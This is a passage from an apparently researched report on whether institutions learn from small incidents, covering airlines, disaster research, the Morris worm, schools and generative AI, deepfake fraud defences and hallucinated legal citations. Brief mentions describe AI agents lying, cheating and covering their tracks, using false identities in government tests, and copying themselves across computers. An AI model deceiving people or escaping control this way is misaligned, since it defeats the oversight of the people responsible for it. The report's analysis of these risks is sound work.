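There are good reasons to doubt the numbers, though. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the standard statistical method, which Madsen and Desai and several others had used. They generated 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so no learning was possible. The method still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

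Part of the reason is how launches are grouped. If a researcher groups them by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends in one failure, because the next launch belongs to a new group. The failure always comes after all the successes in its group, so successes appear to raise the risk, and past failures appear to lower it, even when the outcomes are random.

Bennett and Snyder then used a different method to study how the result of one liver transplant affected the next few. They found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another one more likely. They did not reanalyze the rocket data, and they note that extra controls can weaken the problem. Madsen and Desai's result is therefore in doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

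The overall record of rocketry is also inconclusive. An older NASA presentation found that the global launch success rate was not improving dramatically, and projected that at least one launch in 25 would fail in 2030. The Aerospace Corporation, however, finds that launches become more reliable as experience with a rocket family grows. Both can be true if engineers gradually remove the defects from one design and then meet new ones in the next. AI developers replace their models far more often than rocket builders replace their rockets, which gives them less time to remove the defects from each one.

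### What airlines learn from near misses

Airlines have the best record of learning from small events. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–1960 and 3.8 in 1981–1986, according to Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002). Better aircraft explain some of the drop, but airlines also put a lot of effort into studying minor events. *The invisible work of risk management*, in Risk and Regulation, explains that most airline safety investigators spend their time reviewing reports of small incidents, near misses and operational failures, and few ever examine wreckage.

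Airlines have to learn from small incidents because they can't learn enough from crashes. Tamuz (2004) observes in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that accidents are too infrequent to provide much data and too damaging for ordinary trial and error. Minor events are much more common. The nine largest American airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, and most of the accidents were not fatal.

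Using data on American airlines from 1983 to 1997, Haunschild and Sullivan found that accident rates fell further after errors with varied causes than after errors with similar ones. An airline executive told them about two accidents that happened within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing his plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on an engine drive. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline found that its emphasis on punctual departures had encouraged both mistakes. If the same kind of error had been repeated, the airline would probably have blamed the pilots.

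The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from others' experience and from improvements in technology. Bennett and Snyder list this study among those with a design similar to Madsen and Desai's, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Organisations don't always learn from each other, even in aviation. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

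Near misses are harder to learn from than accidents. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The sample included 64 airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

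According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learn from a near miss only when it fits a category they already recognise and people know that events in that category have caused accidents before. This is a serious limitation for new hazards, because no category of event has a record of causing a catastrophe before the first one happens. The most important near misses are therefore the easiest to dismiss.

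In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep and fast approach, crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Similar landings had ended safely before, so pilots had come to treat them as normal. Laboratory studies of near misses also find that people tend to mistake luck for good practice.

### When the responders are among the victims

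Everything so far assumes that an institution survives the larger event well enough to use what it has learned. E. L. Quarantelli, the sociologist who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, argued that this assumption fails in a catastrophe. He distinguished catastrophes from disasters in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), and again after Hurricane Katrina in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

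Like most disaster researchers, Quarantelli holds that a disaster is more than a large emergency. A fire brigade handles a house fire alone, but researchers counted 348 organisations at the scene of one large factory fire in Canada. In a disaster, hospitals have to lower the standard of care for each patient to treat everyone, and governments may requisition private property. An organisation that is good at emergencies still has to learn to work this way.

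He argues that a catastrophe is another such jump, and lists six differences. A catastrophe damages most of a community's buildings, including those of the emergency services. Local officials can't do their jobs because they are dead, injured or cut off. Neighbouring towns can't help because the same event has hit them. Nearly all everyday services stop at once. National media take over from local ones, and rumours spread further. National leaders become directly involved, and political conflict grows.

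The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a major disaster, but it destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes stayed with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so few people there had friends or relatives who could take them in. Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans, and anecdotal reports suggested that only about two thirds of police officers reported for duty and stayed. The small towns of southern Mississippi received no help from New Orleans, where they would normally have turned for it.

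People who handle small harms seldom get practice working while the harm affects them too. A bank's fraud team can study a scam calmly because the scam hasn't harmed the team. But an engineered epidemic would infect nurses and laboratory staff, and an AI system attacking computer networks could disable the tools its operators need to stop it.

The usual reply comes from all-hazards planning, which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and many other agencies use. Planners prepare for the tasks that most emergencies share, such as warning, evacuating and sheltering people and keeping officials in contact, and then add supplements for particular hazards instead of writing a separate plan for every threat. On this view, a town that practises evacuation for floods is also better prepared for a chemical leak, and it can arrange backups in case its own staff are among the victims.

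Quarantelli concedes that the principles of disaster planning are not necessarily invalid for catastrophes, and that people respond better when plans keep close to what they do every day. Individuals also behave much the same in disasters and catastrophes: they seldom panic, families evacuate together and neighbours help each other. The differences grow with the size of the group. In a catastrophe, organisations assess problems more slowly, exchange worse information and find it harder to coordinate than in a disaster.

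All-hazards planning therefore seems to be a good foundation, but institutions still need specific preparation. General plans help with the consequences of an event, which are often similar whatever caused it. They do much less to stop the cause. An evacuation plan, for example, does not explain how to regain control of an AI system.

### An emergency team built by a modest shock

In computer security, a small incident led to a lasting institution. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A flaw made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. It destroyed no files, and within days researchers had worked out how to stop it.

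The response was improvised. Researchers at several universities disassembled the program, but many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so missed the messages explaining the fix. This was a small version of Quarantelli's problem, since the incident had disabled the channel responders were using.

Within weeks, DARPA funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University to receive incident reports, coordinate responses and warn others. It became known as the CERT Coordination Center, and other countries and companies set up similar teams. In 1990, several of them founded an international forum for sharing information. OpenAI's proposed "AI resilience ecosystem" would include teams of this kind.

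The worm helped because it frightened people but did limited damage. It also showed that there was no one to call during an attack, and having someone to call would be just as useful in a much worse one. CERT had expertise and a way of noticing problems but no power to make anyone fix their software, and large attacks continued. It made later incidents easier to handle, but that doesn't show that the world could handle every incident.

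### When small incidents helped

Small incidents helped when people treated them as failures. NASA dismissed the loss of foam on Atlantis because the mission had succeeded, while SARS and MERS killed relatively few people but frightened governments into changing their institutions. The most useful incidents caused alarm without being catastrophic, but nobody can ensure that such incidents happen before a catastrophe.

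Concern also had to outlast the news coverage. Taiwan, South Korea and the Danube countries used it to secure staff, legal powers, equipment and large budgets before the next event. These gains could still fade, as Canada's early-warning network shows, so institutions have to keep funding capacity that may seem unnecessary for years.

Experience also helped more when the next event resembled the last. Test kits and contact tracing suited a second coronavirus, and a response team could use the same contacts for the next computer worm, but plans for influenza suited COVID-19 poorly. An institution that studies varied failures may do better than one that sees the same failure repeatedly, if it looks for a cause the varied failures share.

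The hardest condition to meet is a small gap in size between past events and the next one. Barcelona and the Danube countries coped with events slightly worse than the ones they remembered, while Malmö and Cape Town failed against events that were far worse. To prepare for a far worse event, an institution would have to build for a size it has never seen, as engineers do when they raise a levee above the highest flood on record.

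## Schools and generative AI

Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes images on request, reached schools before most other public institutions. Schools are a good test of how fast and how well a large, decentralised institution adapts to a technology that arrives without warning, though nobody expects them to stop an epidemic or shut down a runaway AI system. The United States has about 13,000 school districts. States mostly advise them, districts buy software and write rules, and teachers decide what work to set. Hospitals and water utilities are also decentralised, so schools may be a better guide to how they would adapt than a single national agency would be.

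### Bans and reversals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. New York City, which runs the country's largest school system, blocked it on school networks and devices in January 2023, citing concerns about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, Education Week (2023) reported. David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, wrote in the education news site Chalkbeat that schools could still request access to ChatGPT, which the city had put on a list of restricted websites along with YouTube and Netflix.

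Banks lifted the restriction in May 2023, blaming it on "knee-jerk fear", and promised a repository where schools could share what they learned. The city later set up an AI policy office but did not publish draft guidance until March 2026, when parents and teachers complained that the draft did too little to limit AI. Kamar Samuels, by then the schools chancellor, conceded that the city had "missed the mark", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). The city postponed the final version after receiving nearly 6,500 comments.

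In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool to eighth grade (about age 14). The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high-school students can use five approved tools in supervised pilots.

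The Los Angeles school district launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but the platform later failed. By September 2026, senior administrators had blocked generative AI on student devices in all grades without asking the school board. Board members found out at a committee meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026), and one said she had thought the previous year's policy still applied.

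New York's policy changes would be a better sign of institutional adaptation if officials had measured the old policy and found that it failed, but they mostly changed course because of public opposition or new leadership. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the 2026 moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction", much as Banks had described the 2023 ban. Brizard worries that wealthier children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones fall behind, according to Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026).

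### Detectors and handwritten work

Many teachers first turned to detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, often by measuring how predictable its words are. OpenAI released one in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven other detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). The detectors correctly classified nearly all of 88 essays by American eighth-graders but, on average, wrongly flagged as AI-generated about 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable and so more like a model's.

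Some newer commercial detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that the best one made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. Even so, small error rates matter when teachers check everyone. If 1,000 students each hand in an honest essay, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about ten of them. Students who do cheat can try to avoid detection by running the text through a rewriting tool.

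Many states and districts discourage teachers from relying on AI detectors but offer little in their place. According to Chalkbeat (2026), more than a third of states tell schools not to rely solely on detectors, and half of the ten largest districts discourage their use. Paige Wyatt, an English teacher, paid for detection tools herself because her school gave her no help in catching cheating. In Manassas, Virginia, the school board rejected a proposal to add AI misuse to the student code of conduct. One member worried that teachers would have to enforce the rule with no way to identify AI-written work.

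Teachers have gone back to graded work in class, on paper. RAND, a research organisation, similarly recommends that students meet new material at home, with or without AI, and then practise it in class without it. Graded work on paper in class is probably the most durable adaptation schools have made, because a supervised handwritten essay works however good the models become, while AI detectors have to keep up with each new model. However, it takes up lesson time and is a poor test of research or long writing projects.

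### The lag between use and guidance

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, found that 85% of teachers and 86% of students used AI in the 2024–25 school year, and that 50% of students used it for school. According to the news report *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, the nonprofit surveyed roughly 800 teachers and 1,000 high-school students.

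eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026) reports RAND's finding that the share of middle-school, high-school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. The December survey covered more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29. In spring 2026, a national survey of teenagers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 70% used AI for schoolwork.

State guidance came much later. In November 2023, only California and Oregon had any, according to Education Week (2023). By the end of 2025, 34 states had issued guidance, but most students were already using AI for homework.

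| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| New York City blocks ChatGPT | January 2023 | about 1 |
| New York City lifts the block | May 2023 | about 6 |
| Two states have guidance | November 2023 | about 12 |
| 34 states have guidance | End of 2025 | 37 |
| New York City publishes draft guidance | March 2026 | 40 |
| New York City announces its moratorium; at least 37 states have guidance | September 2026 | 45 |

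This is fast by the standards of education. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first state restrictions on phones in schools came 16 years later. But AI also spread faster, because students and teachers already had devices that could run it. Education Week's surveys found that the share of teachers using AI in their classrooms rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025. The share was nearly unchanged at 62% in a survey of 590 teachers between August and October 2026, according to Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026).

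This pattern gives some support to both sides of the dispute over slow adoption. The plateau suggests that AI, like earlier technologies, spreads only so far before reaching people who don't want it. But the earlier jump happened without districts having to buy anything or write a policy, as *AI 2027* would predict.

Guidance can also exist without being useful. *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reports findings from Stanford's AI Index that half of schools have no AI policy. *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) criticises state documents for offering many frameworks and glossaries but few policies that schools can act on.

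*Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of state education officials by the Center on Reinventing Public Education. Of 29 respondents, 27 said their state had communicated a vision for AI in schools or planned to, but only 7 of 28 states and territories had issued or planned binding rules for districts. The states that replied were probably more active than average, so these figures may overstate what states overall have done or planned.

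Teacher training has lagged too. Only about half of American teachers received any training or information about AI from their school in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). In November 2026, 4 in 10 still reported no training (Rubin, *Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*).

Other countries have similar problems. A 2023 UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities found that fewer than 10% had formal policies or guidance on generative AI. In a non-random survey of 756 Canadian teachers between November 2025 and January 2026, about 63% had received no training in how to teach students to use AI sensibly, according to Global News' *Teachers, experts call for unified policies to address AI in classrooms*. In England, school leaders told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that they were struggling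 to keep up.

### Effects on learning

Schools deciding whether to allow AI need to know how it affects learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They randomly assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school, nearly 1,000 students in all, to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers.

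Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse, and those who had used the tutoring version did about as well. The ordinary chatbot had apparently let students get answers without learning the method, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

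World Bank researchers found a better result in Nigeria, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025). Secondary-school students who used a chatbot under teachers' guidance in a six-week after-school programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than a randomly chosen comparison group. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

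These are two of relatively few strong studies. A review of causal research by Stanford's SCALE Initiative, reported by K-12 Dive, identified the lack of high-quality studies of students' own AI use as a major gap. The share of middle-school students who worry that AI is harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% between February and December 2025, but Heather Schwartz of RAND warned that thinking so "isn't proof" (Education Week (2026)). The Turkish students underestimated the harm, so students' beliefs are a poor substitute for testing them.

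### Whether schools learned from their own experience

Schools could have run many such experiments, because thousands of districts tried different policies at the same time, but few measured the results. Harrison and colleagues studied 39 states and territories and classed only 11% as having moved on to practical steps such as pilots and evaluation. Before New York announced its moratorium, city officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Justin Reich, a professor at MIT who studies AI in schools, told Chalkbeat that there was no evidence-based policy and that "we're just making stuff up".

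New York's mayor described the moratorium as "a finite one-year policy", and a group of teachers, parents, students and experts will assess it and publish recommendations. The high-school pilots cover at most five classes per school, so other classes could serve as a comparison. But the city's announcement included no plan for such a comparison, which will make it hard to tell whether the tools helped.

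Experience with phones also made officials quicker to act on AI, which is a clear example of transfer. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, said that New York had more than a decade of research on smartphones and social media before it restricted phones in schools, and that he was glad not to wait another decade with AI (New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)). But the experience with phones may have encouraged officials to treat the two technologies alike, although a well-designed AI tutor and a social media feed probably affect learning quite differently.

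Schools were strongest in legal authority, of the five parts of capacity, and they already had most of it. Districts could always block websites and cancel software, and New York used this power to disable AI features in 38 programs. Districts have no such power over AI developers or over what students do on their own phones.

Schools got better at noticing AI use, but largely because outside organisations ran the surveys. Teachers and officials gained some expertise, though too few received training, and some state agencies relied on nonprofits and universities to write their guidance. Districts could block a website within weeks but took years to agree on a policy. Schools were weakest at learning from the experience afterwards, and New York's planned review is one of the first serious attempts to do so.

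### AI literacy and larger risks

The best argument that schools' response to generative AI matters for catastrophic risks is that schools can teach AI literacy, meaning what AI is, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. Today's students will become voters, jurors, civil servants and engineers. If they understand that an AI system can give confident false answers or behave in ways its makers didn't intend, they may be less easily reassured by empty promises and more willing to support sensible rules.

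Politicians already use evidence relevant to catastrophic AI risks to support policies on AI in schools. Jo Anne Simon, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended the city's school policy by citing a report on OpenAI's misbehaving agents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She said the report showed how easily models could learn to lie, cheat and cover their tracks.

The teaching itself is thin, however. New York requires two 45-minute modules a year, or six hours over four years of high school, covering what AI is, bias, risks, ethics and careers. The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of AI literacy and no consensus on how to teach it. In the September 2026 survey that Rubin reports, 85% of parents wanted schools to teach AI safety, but a lesson on protecting personal data and checking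 a chatbot's answers would satisfy many of them. Such a lesson would teach students little about how a government should respond to a model that can help design a pathogen.

I know of no study that tests whether AI literacy lessons improve anyone's judgement about AI policy, let alone about catastrophic risks. For now, the evidence is therefore closer to the sceptical view that schools' adaptation to generative AI does little to prepare institutions for such risks. Schools have no role in restricting dangerous materials, testing advanced models or shutting down an AI system, and nothing they have done since 2022 has changed that.

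Even if the lessons work, they will take a long time to affect government. A 16-year-old who takes the New York modules in 2026 will be able to vote in 2028 but probably won't be running a regulator until the 2040s. Zaremba thinks society has only years to prepare.

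## Defences against AI fraud and impersonation

Schools seldom measured whether their responses to AI worked, but banks record each year how much criminals steal from their customers. Fraud is also where AI misuse most directly affects institutions with money, staff and legal duties. If practice on present-day harms builds useful capacity anywhere, it should be visible in fraud defence.

### How an impersonation works

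In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said the criminals had based the fakes on YouTube video and audio of the real people.

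Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. He discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen.

An impersonation like this is a chain with four links, and different defences act on each.

| Link | What the criminal needs | Main defences |
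|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Recordings, contact details, facts about the target | Publish less; protect customer records |
| Cloning | Software that copies a voice or face | Labels and provenance records; takedown laws |
| Making contact | A number, account or meeting that looks genuine | Call authentication; email filters |
| Moving money | Someone to approve the payment and an account to receive it | Call-back and dual-approval rules; identity checks; reimbursement duties |

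The criminal needs all four links, so a defender only has to break one. The first is probably the hardest to break, because executives have to speak in public and criminals can use data stolen from a retailer for years.

### What AI fraud costs

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints, with nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warned that the AI figures could be too low, which seems likely because victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned or a message came from a chatbot.

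The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments, at $3 billion, counting cases both with and without AI.

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through fraud in Britain in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The figures don't separate out AI, but the total has stayed between £1.17 billion and £1.31 billion every year since 2020, so AI has not yet caused the surge in losses that many people feared. The attacks have grown, though, and banks blocked £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent, 11% more than the year before.

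British losses to "CEO fraud", the type that hit Arup, fell from £13.4 million in 2022 to £5.6 million in 2025, when there were only 197 cases. A few years of lower losses are weak evidence about the risk of a rare, very large one. A single theft the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled the 2025 total.

### Checking the caller

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to vouch for calls. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use that number, while a B or C means it knows less. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use it to decide whether to block the call.

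Large carriers had to adopt the system by mid-2021, but *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that only 54.3% of calls arrived with a signature. That was the highest share recorded by TransNexus, which published the figures and sells the technology. In 2025, the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged, but smaller ones signed only 17.5%, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). Many small carriers still run older networks that can't carry the signature.

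The grades give the receiving company some information, since robocalls made up 1.7% of A-grade calls and 8.7% of C-grade calls in TransNexus's data. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The phone company that put the calls on the network had given them an A, and later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator.

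In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, the FCC argued that some phone companies neglect basic checks because they earn money from the extra traffic. In one analysis it cited, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls studied. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that phone companies had repeatedly learned through call tracing that one provider was a source of scam calls, but kept carrying them. These companies knew about the problem and could have acted, but lacked a strong enough reason to do so.

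The FCC now wants phone companies to verify the owners, address and finances of every provider whose calls they accept, to monitor those providers and to act on what they find. Even if this works, a call's digital signature only verifies the phone number, not the voice. It would not have protected Arup, whose employee was fooled in a video conference.

### Checking the payment

Under a call-back rule, staff confirm an unusual request by contacting the person through a number they already have. Under a dual-approval rule, a second person must authorise a large payment. Neither rule depends on detecting the fake, so both should keep working however good the fakes become, much as supervised handwritten essays do in schools. The Arup employee in effect made a call-back when he contacted headquarters, but the money had already gone.

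Companies rarely publish the payments that these rules stop, so their success rate is hard to estimate. Consumer banking offers better evidence. British banks use Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. They also show warnings before suspicious payments. These tools work best against scams in which a criminal diverts money that the victim meant to send to someone genuine. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money. Scams that diverted genuine payments caused over half of APP fraud losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million. UK Finance credits warnings and public education, though it did not test their effects separately.

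Over the same period, criminals turned to scams in which the victim intends to pay them, such as fake investments and romances. A name check does not help when the victim already trusts the name. Losses to these scams rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, raising total APP fraud losses by 19% to £576.4 million.

To reduce online card fraud, banks began sending customers one-time passcodes, but criminals learned to talk people into reading them out. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses fell only from £432 million to £424 million.

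Outsiders can also interrupt a scam in progress. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025. The FBI contacts people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. It says it has reached more than 8,000 victims and cut losses by over $500 million since 2024 (HSToday). Both loss estimates come from the organisations that run the schemes and depend on guesses about what victims would otherwise have lost.

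### Making banks pay

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and payment firms to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The receiving firm's share is the more important change, because it gave every firm a reason to look for the accounts criminals use to collect money. Phoebe Seers of Reuters wrote in 2026 that Britain was the only country with such a requirement.

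The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned an evaluation of the first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. According to the PSR, firms now reimburse 97% for claims that the rule covers.

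The evaluation found a fall while the banks' own figures show a 19% rise, mainly because the two date scams differently. Frontier Economics counted scams on the date they happened, but UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the case. Investment scams can take years to come to light, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. But for the same reason, the evaluators could not yet see many of the long-running scams that started after the rule.

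The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluators' best evidence that the rule caused the fall in fraud is that fraud fell most at the firms with the worst earlier records, although firms with unusually bad results often improve anyway. They also think some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as payments abroad. UK Finance's data are consistent with this, since APP losses through international payments rose 40% in 2025.

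Banks responded that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and that technology and telecoms companies should take more responsibility (UK Finance). Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but their argument has some merit because two thirds of APP cases start online. The PSR (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the policy for December. The British rule is still one of the few responses to fraud that anyone has evaluated this carefully.

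### Identity checks, labels and takedowns

Criminals need bank accounts to receive stolen money, so banks check the identity of new customers, increasingly by asking for a selfie and a photograph of an official document. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, warn in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals get past these checks by using deepfakes and by feeding fake images directly into the app.

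The British figures don't yet show a surge. Cases in which someone used stolen or fake documents to open a card account in another person's name fell 13% in 2025, to 21,141. But banks count only the impostors they find, so an account that quietly receives stolen money may never appear in these figures.

Labels and provenance records act on the cloning link. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that records which device or program made the file and how it has been edited. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and others developed. Platforms often remove or ignore these records. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was fake. Criminals can also use software that adds no label, and a live video call leaves no file to inspect. Provenance records may be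 more useful for proving that a recording is genuine.

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, so it is too early to judge the results. The law doesn't cover fraud, and removing a clip doesn't recover money a victim has already sent. Removing scam adverts before people see them is more promising. When UK Finance shared banks' intelligence with one major platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

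### Could these defences stop more than fraud?

Like a fraudster, an AI agent that deceives people to gain access to a system has to make contact through some account or number, pose as someone else, and persuade a person to approve something. Agents have already used false identities in British government tests. A company that requires a call-back before it resets a password would hinder both agents and fraudsters, because the check works as long as the attacker doesn't control the channel used to confirm the request. Phone companies that verify their customers would make it harder for either to obtain a number.

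Suppliers of dangerous things could also check their customers. Some companies that make synthetic DNA to order already ask who is buying and why. A cloud provider could do the same before renting out enough computing power to train a powerful model. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in 2023, borrowing "know your customer" rules from banking. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs.

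These examples are weak evidence that practice on AI fraud carries over to catastrophic risks. Banks' customer checks grew mostly out of laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, decades before cheap voice cloning. DNA companies began screening because of fears about biological weapons. The clearest reuse so far is between industries that fight fraud. Phone regulators are adopting customer checks much like the ones banks use, and mobile networks now send banks live warnings about possible scams. Better identity checks developed against deepfakes might one day protect DNA suppliers and cloud providers too, but this is only a proposal so far.

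Fraud defences also rely on the fraudster's need to get paid, which limits their use against catastrophic risks. Banks look for unusual payments and block the accounts that collect the money. But someone buying DNA for a weapon may pay the normal price from their own account under their real name. An identity check would confirm who they are but wouldn't reveal what they intend. An AI agent copying itself to other computers may not need to move money, and police can't arrest it.

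Unlike DNA suppliers, banks can also tolerate a steady rate of failure. They stop 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud and reimburse most victims of the rest. If suppliers of a dangerous material stopped 70% of malicious orders, each deciding independently, a buyer who tried five suppliers would have an 83% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). If each supplier stopped 99%, the chance would be about 5%.

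Far fewer people will try to buy the means for a biological weapon than try to steal card details, so even an imperfect check could prevent a catastrophe. But because attempts are rare, the people doing the checking get little practice. Banks find out within weeks that criminals have beaten a new safeguard, because customers complain and losses rise, whereas a DNA supplier could use a flawed check for years without knowing.

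## Courts and chatbots

Courts must wait for someone to bring a dispute, whereas a bank's fraud team can look for AI harms itself. The rules courts apply mostly predate the technology. Since 2023, lawyers and litigants have filed documents citing court decisions that chatbots made up, and people have asked judges to hold companies responsible for what a chatbot told someone.

### Invented cases

When asked for legal authorities, a language model can produce a hallucinated citation, a convincing reference to a case that doesn't exist. The first well-known example was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and misled the court. The programmer Simon Willison expected the widely reported case to deter other lawyers, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025)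 he called that assumption naive.

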